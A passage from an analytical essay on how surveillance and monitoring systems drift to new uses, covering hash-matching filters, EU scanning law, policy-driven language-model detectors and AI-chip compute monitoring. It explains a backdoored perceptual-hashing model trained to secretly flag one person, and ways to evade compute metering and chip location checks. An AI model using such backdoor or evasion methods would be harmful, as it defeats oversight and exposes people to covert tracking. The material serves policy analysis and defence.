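The easiest test to apply is whether the permitted uses were widened openly. The 2005 extension of CALEA to broadband passes this test. Washington State's plate-reader law also passes, even though it lets police use the cameras for much more than finding stolen cars, because the legislature decided in public which crimes justified a search.

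Legislators can loosen legal limits on monitoring by changing the law. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing who is responsible for an AI agent in China, acknowledges that a power to trace people for serious crimes could spread to minor infractions and civil disputes. A requirement for legal authorisation wouldn't prevent this if legislators kept adding to the grounds for granting it. The proposal treats this as a problem that no technical protocol can solve, and tries instead to make any such expansion detectable and reversible.

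People who report benefits tend to understate how hard they are to measure. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025, but "helped" could mean anything from identifying a killer to confirming something the police already knew. UWCHR lists independent studies that cast doubt on how well the cameras work, along with a Flock analysis that found them very effective. A useful assessment would compare these cases with similar ones in which police didn't have the data. It should also consider all the current uses together, because ten uses can each pass on their own and still do the combined harm in the worked example. An AI company that reports murder threats to the police and later considers adding lesser crimes would need to do the same.

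Expanded uses are easiest to reverse before the data has spread. A city that cancels a contract can't recall data that another agency has already copied. Some Covid contact-tracing apps avoided much of this problem by keeping records on users' phones. An expiry date in a law at least forces legislators to vote again if they want to keep it. Even cancelling a contract can be difficult. After Evanston, Illinois, dropped Flock in 2025, the company reinstalled its cameras and city officials had to cover them.

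## Changing what a content detector searches for

Systems that search photos, web traffic or messages for forbidden content often compare what they scan with a list, as police cameras check number plates against ICE's list. Whoever controls the list decides what the system looks for.

### How hash matching works

A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file and that serves as the file's fingerprint. An ordinary hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, which makes it easy to evade. Detectors for images therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or compresses a picture. The search has five steps:

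1. Analysts decide which images belong on the list and calculate a hash for each. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit body that lists child abuse images, a person assesses every image first, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. It added 317,101 images and videos in 2025.
2. The list-maker gives companies the hashes without the images, which would be illegal to store in many countries.
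3. When a user uploads or sends a picture, the company's software calculates its hash.
4. The software compares this hash with those on the list and counts the digits that differ. If the number is below a set threshold, the picture matches.
5. A match triggers an action, such as blocking the picture, sending it to a human reviewer or reporting the user.

Suppose a listed image has the hash 10110010. A cropped copy might have the hash 10110110, which differs in one digit. An unrelated photo might have the hash 01001110, which differs in six. With a threshold of three, the software flags only the copy. Real hashes are much longer, but a looser threshold still catches more edited copies and flags more unrelated pictures. A longer list also produces more false matches.

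None of these steps depends on what the listed images show. If someone replaced the list with hashes of protest posters, the same software would find protest posters. An engineer who saw only the hashes could not tell which kind of image they matched, because a hash doesn't reveal the picture it came from.

### Cleanfeed and the film studios

The best-documented change of target involved a list of web addresses instead of image hashes. In 2004 the British internet provider BT launched Cleanfeed, which blocks pages that the IWF has listed for showing child abuse. According to the High Court's judgment in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014), the system first picks out requests to any server that hosts a listed page, then compares the full addresses of those requests with the list.

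BT foresaw that copyright holders might want to use Cleanfeed. In 2004, a BT director said the company was unlikely to be sued and "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great (McIntyre, 2011, *Newzbin2*).

Six film studios took BT to court to make it block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. An industry representative said the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and already had Cleanfeed. The studios won in July 2011. The judge reasoned that the order was clear and feasible because it relied on a system "which BT already employs for a different purpose". McIntyre concluded that BT had "shot itself in the foot" by building Cleanfeed.

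SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces the final order, which gave BT 14 days to comply and accepted Cleanfeed as sufficient. The studios could add new Newzbin2 addresses by notifying BT in writing, without returning to court. BT could safely suspend Cleanfeed only with the studios' written consent, so it was no longer free to cancel the system, as it had counted on being in 2004.

By October 2014 film studios, record companies and the Premier League had obtained blocks on about 40 sites, and the internet providers had stopped opposing them. The owner of the Cartier and Montblanc brands then asked for blocks on six sites selling counterfeits, arguing that the court should consider only the cost of its own request. The judge rejected this argument because the providers had to bear the combined cost of all the orders, but he granted the blocks anyway. Officials tend to leave out the combined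 effect when they approve new uses one at a time, although the judge was considering costs to companies, not harm to users.

Keeping the systems separate didn't protect other providers from piracy orders. Sky built a second system to comply, at a six-figure cost, and TalkTalk used the one that ran its parental controls. An existing filter made the first case easier to win, but once the courts had accepted the principle, they also applied it to companies that used their child abuse filters for nothing else. Separation still helps, because a mistake in a studio's list can't disrupt the blocking of child abuse images.

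The widening was at least public. A judge heard both sides, explained the decision and could point to a copyright statute. There was also evidence of a benefit. An expert for the brand owners found that British traffic to blocked video sites fell by 71% while traffic from the rest of the world rose by 28%. The piracy orders also made Cleanfeed easier to study. Richard Clayton, who had researched the system, noted in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will LBT be blocked?* that testing it had previously meant risking a visit to a child abuse site. Researchers could now test it on a site that was legal to view.

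### Sharing hashes of terrorist content

Technology companies have applied hash matching to terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that began with four members in 2017. When one member finds a video of an attack, it can add the video's hash to a shared database so that other members can look for copies. Each company applies its own rules to a match, so removal isn't automatic. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the forum had 39 members at the end of 2025, and the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items.

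At first, GIFCT's database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIL. In 2019, the year a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, GIFCT added footage made by attackers. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. It now also labels content by behaviour, and about three-quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts.

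GIFCT announced these changes and consulted outsiders, and companies had good reason to act on the Christchurch video. But applying the new criteria takes more judgement than checking whether a group is on the UN list, because people may disagree about what glorifies terrorism. A clip also has the same hash whether someone posts it as propaganda or as evidence of a crime.

Few people check these judgements after a hash enters the database. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of it was favourable, but it is weak evidence about the other 98%. Companies also delete the original files when their retention periods end, and may then be unable to check what a hash stands for.

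### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would search photos uploaded to iCloud for known child abuse images. Companies normally run such searches on their own servers, but Apple planned to start the comparison on the user's phone, an approach called client-side scanning. The phone would attach an encrypted result to each photo, and Apple could read the results only after an account had enough matches.

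Apple expected to set that number at 30, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). The high number protects innocent users. If the software wrongly matches one photo in 100,000, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but almost no chance of 30 if the errors are unrelated. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that Apple's servers would then check the matches with a second, independent hash before a person looked at them.

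Those checks limit mistakes but don't control what goes on the list. To control that, Apple promised to include an image only if at least two child protection organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied it. It also said it would give every user the same list and refuse government demands to add anything else.

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other prominent cryptographers and security researchers opposed client-side scanning altogether, arguing that it could fail, that criminals could evade it and that governments could abuse it. They rejected the claim that running the scan on the device made it safer. A phone holds private notes and family photos as well as messages, and a scanner installed to find one kind of content would create pressure to search for others.

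The rule about two organisations partly addresses this objection, since one government alone could not have added a picture. Two governments working together might have done so, and a law could have forced Apple to change the rule. BT's experience suggests that a company's intention to refuse offers little protection once a court can order it to comply.

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. It had abandoned the plan by December 2022, according to an earlier post listed in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025). Because the system never launched, no government tested Apple's promises about the list.

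### A fingerprinting model with a hidden purpose

Even a list that contains only what it should may not be enough if someone has tampered with the program that calculates the hashes. Modern hashing programs are neural networks, and Jain, Creţu and colleagues trained some to recognise a particular person's face while still finding copies of known images (*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, 2023).

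Ordinary training takes two edited copies of a picture and adjusts the model until their hashes are close together, while pushing the hashes of different pictures apart. Jain and colleagues added 100 photos of one target person and treated them all as copies of the same picture. They treated every photo of anyone else as a separate picture, so that the model would not become a general face recogniser. Training minimised a combined error:

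*L* = (1 − *w*) × *L*(copies) + *w* × *L*(target's face)

Here *w* sets how much the hidden task counts. The researchers trained ten such models, each for a different target, and ten ordinary ones for comparison.

The attacker also needs to add an entry to the list that the target's photos will match. To create it, the attacker averages the hashes of the target's photos, then slightly alters an illegal image until its hash is close to that average. An auditor who inspects the entry sees an illegal image that appears to belong there, whereas a portrait would give the scheme away. The researchers demonstrated this step with pictures of dogs in place of illegal images. One added image per target was usually enough.

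| Median result | Ordinary models | Models with the hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million pictures, whole system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden purpose did not obviously change the model's normal performance or its number of false alarms. One model trained to find all ten people still flagged 51.3% of new photos of them. An auditor could detect this by testing the model on pictures of the target, but would need to know who the target was.

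The model would work better as a first filter than as proof of identity. If it searched a billion photos of people, 1,000 of which showed the target, then at the rates in the experiment it would flag about 670 photos of the target and nearly 83,000 of other people. An intelligence agency could easily run ordinary face recognition on a set that small.

This attacker has to supply the hashing program, get an image onto the list and see the flagged photos. That is a lot of access, though a government that mandated scanning might have it. Apple's second hash would probably have rejected the false matches, because only the rigged program would match a photo of the target to the altered image. The attacker would then have to tamper with both programs. Nobody has shown that a deployed scanner contains such a feature, but Juniper's firewalls show that a component can do its advertised job while also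 serving someone with secret knowledge of it.

### The European Union's scanning proposal

The European Union has been negotiating a child sexual abuse law, known to its opponents as Chat Control, since 2022. The Commission's original proposal included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which normally only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a position without a general duty to scan, according to a report quoted by Tsai.

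Scanning is voluntary for now. Until 3 April 2028, an interim regulation adopted in July 2026 lets providers search messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan such messages.

The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. The European Parliament wants compulsory searches that target particular suspects, require prior approval and look only for known images. The negotiators disagree about what providers may look for, and each option needs a different kind of detector. Hash matching can find known images, but finding new ones requires software that classifies what a picture shows. Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, requires software that interprets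 a conversation.

At least nine governments want to allow all three, according to a German diplomatic cable described in a longer Chinese version of the digest, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). Spain's representative said a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission said legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching throughout the EU. The IWF argues that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. Child rights groups want a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming.

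The German Bar Association opposes searching everyone's messages without suspicion, and says mass surveillance doesn't become lawful when it is voluntary for companies. It wants searches to require a judge's order and a specific suspect, and to cover only known material, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

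The supporters' case is strongest for known images, where people have already checked the material the detector searches for. It is weaker for grooming, because software must classify private conversations that nobody has assessed. A law can limit whose messages a provider searches by requiring a judge's order, and it can limit what the provider searches for by allowing only known images. It could include either limit without the other.

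Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages by late November. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The bar association warns that this could allow messages to be scanned on phones before they are encrypted. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considers that far from certain. If they fail, the interim rules still apply until 2028.

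### When the target list is a written policy

A list of hashes can't catch grooming, because every conversation is different. A company could instead give a language model a written description of what to flag. The same method can search chatbot conversations for almost any subject, with the description serving as the target list.

Suppose the policy tells the model to flag users who ask for help making explosives, and someone adds "or organising an unauthorised demonstration". The detector can start flagging protest organisers with the next conversation. Jain and colleagues needed dozens of photos and a new round of training to add a target, but here a few added words are enough. The detector can also catch plans that nobody has written down before, whereas a hash list finds only copies of files already on it.

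Deleting a word can also change what a detector flags. If "credible threats of violence" becomes "threats of violence", the detector may start flagging jokes and song lyrics. The targets can change even if the wording stays the same, because a new model may interpret it more broadly.

Outsiders would struggle to notice a change in what a detector searches for. People who try to visit a blocked website can tell that it is blocked, but a company can flag content on its server without the user seeing any sign of it. The company's public usage policy might not change either, since the detector can follow a separate, more detailed text. AI companies vary in how they write and use these texts.

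A written policy has one advantage over a hash list in that an auditor with access can read it. The company could keep every version, record who approved it and run each new one on the same set of test conversations. If the new version flagged protest plans that the old one ignored, the auditor would see the difference. But the auditor would miss the change if the test set contained no protest plans, just as an auditor without photos of the target would miss the hidden purpose in Jain and colleagues' models. A cryptographic proof that the text was unchanged wouldn't help if someone had trained the extra target into the model.

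## Compute monitoring and what its records expose

Most compute monitoring records only which AI chips are running, where they are and who is paying for them, whereas a program that searches messages has to read them. Someone who stole compute records could still learn a lot about a company's plans, because training a leading AI model occupies thousands of chips for weeks and would show up in the records.

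*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and rates how close each is to being usable. Most proposals under discussion take one of five forms, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Form | What is collected | Who holds it | What an intruder could gain | What a government with other aims could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Owners, key staff, stated purpose | Cloud provider, sometimes the chip maker | A list of who is building AI and with how much capacity | Names of firms to pressure or sanction |
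| Location checks | Chip identity and reply times | Chip maker, then the regulator | A map of who has which chips | Knowledge of another country's computing capacity |
| Usage metering | Chip-hours, power use or counts of operations | Cloud provider, or a component in the chip | The size and timing of a rival's training runs | A basis for rationing computing |
| Workload classification | Patterns of power, memory and network use | Cloud provider or regulator | Clues to what a rival is developing | A way to single out one kind of work |
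| Remote licensing or shutdown | Licence requests and expiry dates | Whoever issues the licences | The ability to unlock chips or disable them | The ability to cut off a company or a country |

The last two columns are projections. There is no well-documented public case of anyone stealing a chip-location database, or of a government turning compute records against a critic or a rival. The documented harms come from other kinds of monitoring, and the closest parallel is the American use of UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

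### Who is renting the chips

Ansari notes that cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips are networked and how much power they draw, both for billing and to detect fraud. An identity check modelled on those used by banks adds to these records the customer's real owners, key staff and stated reason for wanting the chips.

In November 2026 the United States gave overseas providers a strong reason to make such checks. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect three days later. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more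 than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If these points are the measure that US chip rules normally use, the limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

An operator applying this limit needs records of where each customer is headquartered and how much capacity each Chinese customer is using. Identifying the headquarters may mean tracing a Singapore subsidiary to a parent in Beijing. US export rules generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, so operators are likely to accumulate this information.

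A rival lab could use such files to learn how much computing a Chinese company had rented. Chinese intelligence could learn which front companies the operator had identified and which it had missed, much as a stolen list of tapped phones would reveal who was under surveillance.

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is also collecting customer records. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires lists of customers and their needs from "neoclouds", the cloud firms that buy its chips and rent them out, before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment. The lists are meant to keep chips from Chinese firms, but Nvidia could also use them to see which businesses are growing fastest, and then to set prices or decide who gets scarce chips. Nobody has shown that it does this. If it did, a company would be repurposing the records, which export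 controls are not designed to prevent.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to apply the remote-access rule worldwide, although the rule particularly concerns countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The mandate for these records therefore comes partly from a US regulation and partly from Nvidia's own policy, which the company can change without a public process.

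### Working out where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server whose position is known. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The signal has to go there and back, which means halving the time:

maximum distance = speed × delay ÷ 2

If the answer returns in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so a chip connected by fibre is within about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and equipment takes time to respond. Each millisecond of processing adds about 100 km to the fibre estimate.

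A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply to the server, but can't make it seem nearer than it is without extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting a copy in a machine close to the server. The check therefore depends on how well that key is protected.

How much a 10-millisecond reply proves about a chip's location depends on where the server is. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take over 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be on the mainland. An equally fast reply to a server in Hong Kong proves almost nothing, since the chip could be in Shenzhen, Taiwan or Vietnam.

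Closer servers give tighter limits on where a chip could be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that accuracy is about 20 miles at best. Over fibre, that would require a server close enough for a reply within about a third of a millisecond. Twenty miles is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building. If someone moved chips from an approved data centre to a warehouse across town, the delay might not show it.

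The delay also doesn't reveal what the chip is running or for whom. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre passes the check even if a Chinese lab has rented it, so the remote-access rule depends on customer records.

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, collects much more than reply times. Nvidia says a small program on the customer's server continually sends measurements to a cloud service, where data-centre operators can check the health of their chips. Converge Digest reports that these measurements include power draw, memory bandwidth, temperature and how busy each chip is. Operators can inspect the program's source code to see what it collects, which is a useful safeguard if they also check that the program on their servers matches the published code.

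Nvidia's location-tracking software was initially opt-in (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*), and TechRound reported Nvidia's assurance that it could not control any machine running the software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, but the company has not given a start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips and that BIS audits draw on its records.

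In less than a year, optional maintenance software became a source of evidence for a government agency about some customers. Nvidia announced the change and gave a reason, so this wasn't hidden function creep. But a location check needs only a chip's identity and a signal delay, and customers who must now install the software to prove where their chips are may be sending much more data.

### Measuring how much computing someone uses

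Metering adds up a customer's use of chips over time. Suppose a regulator wants to know about every AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training a model to the threshold would take 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days.

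Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to issue warnings as a customer approaches such a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The system would be fairly unintrusive, but a developer could evade it by dividing the work among providers. If each provider issues a warning at half the threshold, or 3.5 million chip-hours, a developer could reach the full threshold by using about 2.3 million at each of three providers without triggering a warning.

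Regulators could close this gap by pooling the providers' records. But the pooled database would show every large customer's activity across the industry, so a thief would gain far more from it than from any one provider's files. For example, an outsider who saw 10,000 chips run at full power for a month and then stop could estimate the size of a company's next model and might guess roughly when it would appear, which investors and competitors would pay to know.

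The EU now relies on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical system for checking such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. Electricity use gives a rough outside check, because a large training run draws high power for a long time. But climate simulations and other heavy computing can show the same pattern, and no published study has measured how often the method would raise a false alarm.

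A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power, but engineers built them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. A more secure design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip.

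Nobody has built a working meter of this kind. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain one. Because the meter would count operations by monitoring everything that passes through it, someone could alter it to copy some of that data, including a company's model or its customers' data. This risk is hypothetical, but a cloud provider's billing records don't create it.

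### Inferring what the chips are doing

Researchers have trained software to detect from the outside whether a group of chips is training an AI model or doing something else, using measurements like power use, network traffic, memory bandwidth and processor activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, in tests where nobody tried to disguise what the chips were doing. It is unknown how well such software would work against a customer who did.

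Even the cooperative result could produce many false suspicions. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 200 are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would identify 190 of the training runs but also flag 490 of the other 9,800 jobs. An official who treated each flag as proof of AI training would be wrong in 490 of 680 cases.

Fleet Intelligence already collects several of the measurements that these classifiers use. Moving from checking where a chip is to guessing what it does might therefore require only a new analysis of records that Nvidia already holds. There is no evidence that Nvidia or BIS is doing this, though outsiders would struggle to tell.

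A government might want the same analysis for purposes unrelated to AI safety or smuggling. For instance, an intelligence agency could look for signs that a foreign laboratory was running weapons simulations. Existing classifiers have not been proven able to detect such simulations, but a foreign government might refuse the monitoring just because it suspected this use.

### Licences and off-switches

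All the forms of monitoring so far produce information. Licensing would also give someone control over whether a chip works. In the version known as offline licensing, the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer:

1. The issuer signs a licence with a secret key, allowing a particular chip a set amount of computing.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature.
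3. The chip deducts each operation from its allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that governments might want a system of renewable chip licences if the risks from AI grow, or when they deal with less trusted users. It could let countries that don't trust each other trade chips under agreed limits. But an issuer could refuse to renew licences for reasons outside the agreement, such as a trade dispute. If licences lasted a month, a bank or hospital that relied on the chips could lose the use of them within weeks without breaking any rule.

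An intruder who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, unless each licence needed signatures from several independent parties. A stolen key might be very hard to replace. In one design that Ansari describes, the chips check signatures against a key fixed in read-only memory. That would stop anyone from swapping the key, as someone did with the constant in Juniper's firewalls, but existing chips might then have no way to reject licences signed by the thief.

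O'Gara and colleagues want engineers to develop flexible tools that governments can later choose to use or ignore, because chips take years to design and nobody can predict every policy. This is a reasonable response to slow hardware development, but it could fill data centres with dormant capabilities. They also suggest that chip makers could use monitoring to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming chips. Monitoring justified by national security would then also protect a company's prices.

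The same paper warns that governments could use badly designed mechanisms for surveillance and for suppressing legitimate activities, and that companies might lose trade secrets. These harms, like the benefits the paper describes, are predictions. No public account describes a government disabling a customer's AI chips through a licensing system, because no such system is in general use.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

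The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some monitoring of exported AI chips compulsory. The May 2025 text, in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip it covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

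- Within a year of the act becoming law, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, so that it can reliably check whether anyone has diverted them.
- The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce chooses, and periodic on-site audits or inventories would satisfy the requirement, as would location checks by signal.
- Commerce must make companies report to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden places, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The duty covers evidence of tampering too.
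- Commerce may keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.
- Within two years Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms, and it then has up to two more years in which it may require them.

An audit would expose less about a customer than continuous telemetry, since inspectors count chips on one day and then leave. It is also easier to cheat because, as Rehman points out, "periodic" visits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Unannounced inspections would fix much of this problem without a permanent stream of data, though they would cost more and need the host country's consent.

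The reporting duty could cast suspicion on customers who have done nothing wrong. A data centre might lose contact because of a broken cable, or block the signal because its security staff distrust outside software. If either went on long enough, it would have to be reported, and BIS would then hold a file on the customer.

The optional register of chips and their users would be the most valuable of these records to steal. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, and companies often announce them, so a thief would gain mainly the locations of smaller sites and the names of users. Rehman, who wants a stricter law, argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. That use may be worthwhile, but it differs from catching smugglers, and Rehman proposed it before Congress had passed the act.

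In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill and is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the act may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That wording stops Commerce from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a company from installing one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law.

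An earlier version would have gone further towards control by directing Commerce to assess mechanisms that check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The March text still calls for an assessment of stronger mechanisms, so the ban on requiring anything that hinders a chip matters most at that later stage.

The act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A move to attach it to that bill, along with two other measures against chip exports to China, was under way by July 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026)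 describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The act was then close to passing, but as of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, and its provisions could differ from the March version.

### Nvidia's objections and the Clipper chip

Nvidia opposed government-required features in its chips for much of 2025. In August, it said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and argued that hackers would exploit them. It compared such features to the Clipper chip, which failed in the 1990s.

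The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while still letting the police decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key. The government would split a copy of the key in two and give the halves to separate agencies, which would release them only for an authorised wiretap. With every call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified the chip, so the police could find the right key, and contained the call's own key in encrypted form. With both halves of the chip's key, the police could decrypt any call made with that chip.

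In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to defeat the police access while keeping the encryption. The receiving chip tested the block with only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed and send that instead of the genuine one. The call would go through, but the police could not recover its key. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and officials had effectively abandoned the scheme by 1996.

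Blaze documented a design flaw that helped users evade monitoring. Critics warned most about someone stealing the stored keys and listening to private calls, but that danger remained hypothetical, perhaps only because there were so few calls to listen to.

Clipper differs from location checks in one important respect. Anyone with both halves of a Clipper key could decrypt conversations, whereas a thief with a chip's identification key could fake its location but couldn't use that key to read the owner's data. The Decoder reports that software experts told Reuters location checks were possible without weakening chip security. Clipper is more like remote licensing, where a small group would hold secrets that affect every chip, or a guarantee processor with access to everything passing through it.

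Nvidia's conduct has weakened its case against location checks. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the company privately told Bill Foster, the act's co-sponsor, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Nvidia has since built a tracking tool and made it compulsory for some customers. This doesn't refute its objection to kill switches, which an attacker could use to do much more harm than misreporting a location would.

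Supporters also argue that checks would allow more trade. The CAIS Action Fund says that without them BIS must either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point but add that governments would need to be extremely confident in the checks before relaxing controls. They also suggest that location data could help deactivate chips found in forbidden countries. The act's limit on kill switches is meant to prevent such deactivation, but someone designing a location system for other reasons might well want it.

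Chip smuggling is better documented than the abuse of chip location records. TechRound reports that US prosecutors have brought cases over an alleged attempt to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips into China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the problem to the Senate in December 2026. The abuse of location records is a projection from what has happened to phone companies' records, and no case involving chips supports it yet. The risk is a good reason to collect little data and delete it early, but not a strong reason to refuse every check.

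Foreign buyers may be harder to reassure than American lawmakers. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do, and no public evidence supports the suspicion. But an American company holds the records in Fleet Intelligence, and American audits use them, so a foreign customer who trusts the hardware might still object to the monitoring.

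### How US intelligence used UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments, especially the United States, lent it most of its specialists and much of its equipment. Its inspectors could enter military and industrial sites that foreign spies could not easily reach.

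UNSCOM also left cameras at some of the sites. At first inspectors had to collect the recordings, but the commission later added radio transmitters and relay stations so that its staff could watch from Baghdad. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence personnel had installed and maintained this system, and had hidden antennas in the relay stations. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their forces. According to the newspaper, the operation ran for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge, and most of what it collected had little to do with banned weapons.

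UNSCOM ran its own separate eavesdropping programme to find out how Iraq was concealing weapons, which was arguably part of its job. With the hidden antennas, however, people with authorised access used the inspection system to collect military intelligence for their own government. US officials acknowledged giving UNSCOM intelligence help but denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government.

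The damage to the inspections is harder to measure. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM and accused it of spying for years, partly for its own reasons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The main newspaper reports came out afterwards, so they can't have caused the withdrawal, but they made it much harder to defend UNSCOM's return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a new body whose staff were to be UN employees rather than officials on loan. Inspections did not resume until November 2002.

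International checks on AI would face the same difficulty if one country supplied the equipment. A treaty might call for power sensors, network monitors or guarantee processors in data centres, and the countries best able to build them would include those with the most interest in spying on the others. The host would have to allow these devices beside its most valuable computers. Testing whether they report computing use accurately could miss spying, as UNSCOM's relay stations could carry the camera signals properly while the hidden antennas picked up other signals. The host would need to examine the hardware for functions that the treaty doesn't mention, and the other parties would then have to make sure that the host hadn't learned from the examination how to cheat.

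## Logs of AI conversations and who can demand them

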